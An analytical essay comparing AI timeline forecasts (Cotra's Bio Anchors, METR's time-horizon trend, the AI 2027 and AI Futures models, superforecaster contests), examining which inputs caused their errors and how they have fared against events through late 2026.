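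The growth rate of effective compute mattered more than the estimates based on brains and evolution. Suppose AI in 2020 had a trillionth of the computation it needed. If effective compute grows 3.6× a year, the gap closes in about 22 years. At 10.7× a year, it closes in less than 12. (Cotra's own date was later than this suggests, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly in later decades.) At the slower rate, if her biological estimate of the computation needed was ten times too high, correcting it would move the date by less than two years. Correcting a millionfold error would move it by about 11.

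The blogger nostalgebraist came close to finding the fault in advance. He mainly objected that Cotra's report was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue, which turned out not to matter much. But he also mentioned briefly that its forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, noticed that Cotra had entered single values for such rates when she should have used ranges. This made the model overconfident, and it implied less than a 10 percent chance of dates as early as those in today's typical forecasts.

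When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date moved to 2030. This counts in the model's favour, since one bad input explains most of the error. But the evidence that the 2050s are too late is mostly that other forecasters now expect AGI sooner. Alexander, who wrote the retrospective, also helped write *AI 2027*, one of the earliest of those forecasts. Friedman's test can't be applied yet, because it compares predictions with events and AGI hasn't arrived.

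Yudkowsky's objection is hard to judge for the same reason. He argued that AGI would come before the 2050s either because existing methods succeeded early or because people found new ones first, and the first possibility looks more likely so far. Astral Codex Ten considers the "reasoning" models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, a real break in the trend but not the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. Nobody can tell whether the brain was a useful guide until somebody has trained an AGI and can count the operations.

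### A trend line with almost no theory

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead started from measured performance. It gave AI models a set of mostly software tasks and recorded how long skilled people took to do the same work. A model's "time horizon" is the human working time of tasks it has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forecaster can extend that trend without a theory about brains, chips or algorithms, assuming only that whatever has been driving progress will keep doing so at the same rate.

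Estimates of the doubling time for AI models' time horizons have fallen. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours.

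The best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. On the original trend, which doubled every seven months, the horizon would have been about 7 hours in November 2026 and would have reached 27 hours only at the end of 2027. It reached 27 hours in November 2026, so the trend's prediction was too low by a factor of four, or about 13 months late. This comparison is rough because METR measured the newer models on new and harder tasks.

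Cotra, who by then worked at METR, tried to allow for the acceleration. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from about 5 for its predecessor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. If METR's November figure of 27 hours is the right comparison, her January forecast was close and she gave up on it too soon.

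The measurements are noisy enough to cause this sort of confusion. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) acknowledged that when it revised its tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Moving all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow, though an error that gets worse with longer tasks would. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible source of such an error, which is that METR may have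 used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

### What does a 27-hour horizon mean?

The trend has forecast METR's own measurements well, though it has been a little slow. But Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how engineers, executives and journalists share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That conclusion depends on the further assumption that METR's tasks are like most people's work.

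METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and companies can easily train AI on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability had sped up since the first reasoning models, but warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR has since added some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful.

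OpenAI and Google have published data on how their staff use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses this data to calculate the length of tasks that the companies' models complete 80 percent of the time. METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as the figure based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one based on Google's.

Part of this gap may come from the tasks. A test contains mostly things that its designers believe can be done, while people at work also ask for things that turn out to be impossible. If a fifth of the requests are impossible, even a perfect system can't complete more than 80 percent of them. Naam also inferred the METR-style estimates from scores on a general index of AI ability, rather than taking them from METR's own measurements. Naam's evidence about growth is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's internal horizon grew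 much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies, though four months at one company is a short record.

### The AI 2027 models

*AI 2027* added a theory to METR's trend to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do any of an AI company's programming as well as its best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. One of its two models extended the time horizon until it was long enough for that job, and allowed for AI speeding up AI research along the way. The forecast also gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10 percent less time than the one before, on the argument that going from one-year projects to two-year projects takes fewer new skills than going from one hour to two.

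In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of both models, objecting in particular to this assumption. If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. This infinite series sums to 10T. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how many months different increases in the horizon would take.

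| Increase in time horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold | 45 | 29 |
| About a millionfold | 90 | 40 |
| About a trillionfold | 180 | 44 |

If the horizon has to grow a trillionfold rather than a thousandfold, the forecast date is more than 11 years later with steady doubling, but only 15 months later if the doublings accelerate. In the accelerating version, the forecasters could be very wrong about today's horizon, or about the horizon a superhuman coder needs, without much effect on the date. The date depends almost entirely on the choice of curve, and the past data weren't enough to determine which curve was right.

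titotal also found plain mistakes. For example, the curve that the team had shown the public didn't match the one in their simulation. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits "a few outright errors". Fixing these and other weaknesses moved the median of the time-horizon model, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The team still rejected titotal's description of the model as bad, on the grounds that the alternative to a flawed model was intuition alone.

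They replaced it in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which they have revised several times. These are their median dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
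| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The changes came partly from data and partly from impressions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR published new measurements. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by Opus 4.6. With a doubling every four months, the second change alone moves the automated coder's forecast arrival about six months earlier.

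By August the team had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They preferred to start from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. For the simplest version, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

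The weakest input is the estimate of how much AI helps now. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI very useful were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average uplift of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to autumn 2027. Changing the target from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months.

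### How the scenario's own predictions did

*AI 2027* also contains predictions about ordinary things, with dates attached, and its team later checked them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. This figure averaged over categories of prediction. Counting each prediction equally would have given 75 percent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was a worse measure. They later raised their estimate to about 75 percent, and in August to between 70 and 90 percent.

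AI 2027's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The forecasters judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including that coding agents would take instructions like an employee and that assistants for shopping and errands would struggle to find users.

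The result for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of the central projection that the forecasters' 2025 model implied for a scenario this fast, but only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve on their published graph. Readers who relied on the graph therefore got a worse forecast than the forecasters had meant to make.

Little of this tests the assumptions that made *AI 2027* controversial. Revenue in 2025 didn't depend on what goals a future AI would have or whether AI would take over AI research. The scenario depends on AI greatly speeding up research. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo rated progress on that measure as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

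Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up in AI research was well ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers with unusual access to the company estimated that its AI progress was running at about twice the historical rate. They wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, a level that *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

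The forecast clearly failed despite its very short lead time, and this time the model's prediction was too slow. In the same post, the team considers several explanations, including wrong inputs and faults in the model's structure, but doesn't settle on one. The evidence against the model isn't conclusive, because if the true rate is at the bottom of METR's range, AI contributed only about a 1.2-fold speed-up. Outsiders can't judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

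If advanced AI does arrive in 2027, the faulty model of April 2025 will have been closer than the corrected one. The errors titotal found would still matter, because a forecast can be right when two mistakes cancel out, and that can't be relied on to happen again.

### Experts and superforecasters

People who forecast without an explicit model have also had their AI predictions scored, and the first results were poor. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on AI tests a year ahead. The best system at the time scored about 7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters' combined median for June 2022 was 13 percent, but the actual score was 50 percent. They also predicted a score of 57 percent on a broad test of academic knowledge, and the actual score was 67.5 percent.

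The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had a similar outcome. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median domain expert gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts were wrong too, but they had thought it almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had. The two groups were equally accurate on the tournament's questions as a whole, so the experts' knowledge of AI seems to have improved their forecasts about AI but not many of their other forecasts.

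More recent forecasts have been too high in some cases and too low in others. In a survey about 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81 percent. They also predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. The earlier contests gave reason to expect faster progress than forecasters predict, and in 2025 this held for revenue but not for fixing software bugs, which SWE-bench Verified tests.

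These errors are hard to trace to assumptions because most of the forecasters didn't write theirs down. A habit of expecting slow change, like that of the skeptics in the institute's 2023 project, would explain the forecast of a 2.3 percent chance of a gold medal, but that is a guess. Cotra's mistake about algorithms was larger than most of these forecasters' errors, and others found it because she had published the number and her reasons for it.

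### Computation or algorithms?

Bio Anchors and most later compute-centric models assume that computation drives progress. The latest evidence from AI companies seems at first to go against this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helped make "scaling laws" famous in 2020, which are formulas that predict how much a model improves when its developers use more computation and data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

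GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, so these models used less than a thousand times as much computation. Growth of 2.8 times a year, as in the first row of the Bio Anchors table, would have multiplied computation by about 480 over the same six years. Cotra's forecast of computation therefore looks reasonable for these models, and algorithms account for even more of her error.

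If the assumption refers to the computation used in the final training run, Kaplan's statement is strong evidence against it. But researchers also need computation to run the experiments in which they discover better algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with few chips might therefore find few algorithms. Nobody has separated the effects of chips and algorithms well, partly because companies have gained more chips and better algorithms at the same time.

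Effective compute avoids the problem by counting better algorithms as extra computation. This is a useful way to account for progress, but it can make the theory too hard to refute. If forecasters calculate algorithms' contribution by subtracting the growth in computation from the total improvement in AI, any amount of progress will fit the theory. Their forecasts can be proved wrong only if they predict that contribution in advance, as Cotra did.

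In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each further improvement should take more computation than the last.

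This could mean that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had trouble with larger training runs for two years, fixed the problem, and then released two years of ordinary improvements at once. If so, the fairest figure is the average over the four years, roughly 0.05 a year, which is about twice the earlier rate and a third of the later one. Another year of data should help to decide between the explanations, because a backlog would raise the rate only temporarily.

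Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. A forecaster who tracked only pretraining in 2024 would have missed one of the largest recent changes in AI.

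The opposite happened in 2026, when loss fell much faster than before but general measures of capability stayed on trend. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### Have detailed models done better than simple ones?

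The evidence so far suggests that adding detail has helped less than getting one growth rate right. Bio Anchors was by far the most elaborate of these forecasts, but its treatment of evolution and the brain hardly affected the error. METR's trend line used a single number, which was also wrong, but it took only a few new models to reveal the error.

Detail did help in one case. *AI 2027* assumed that progress would accelerate, which matched the growth of time horizons up to early 2026 better than a steady seven-month doubling did. But a steady four-month doubling would have fitted about as well, and a few years of data aren't enough to distinguish it from early acceleration. The two trends would give very different dates for a horizon of several years.

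Agreement between models has done little to protect forecasts from error. In August 2026 the team found that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates for the automated coder, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. By November they had moved their dates for full automation of research forward sharply. All three methods fed into the same larger model, so they could share its mistakes. Harris objects to treating models as independent measurements for this reason.

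Unlike a trend line, a detailed model can describe what happens once AI is doing the research. A trend line doesn't include how better AI speeds up progress, so it can't predict the effect of that feedback or of a chip shortage. This is a reason to build detailed models even if the dates they predict are no more accurate.

The November update will allow a more direct comparison. Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations and their full model to forecast when AI would be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers. The simple methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model gave a median date of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times. The date moved later when they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

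By the end of 2028 it should be clear whether the simple methods or the detailed one came closer, or whether all of them gave dates that were too early. But the dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down, and the same post urges companies to pause. If they do, that assumption will be false and the forecasts can't be compared this way.
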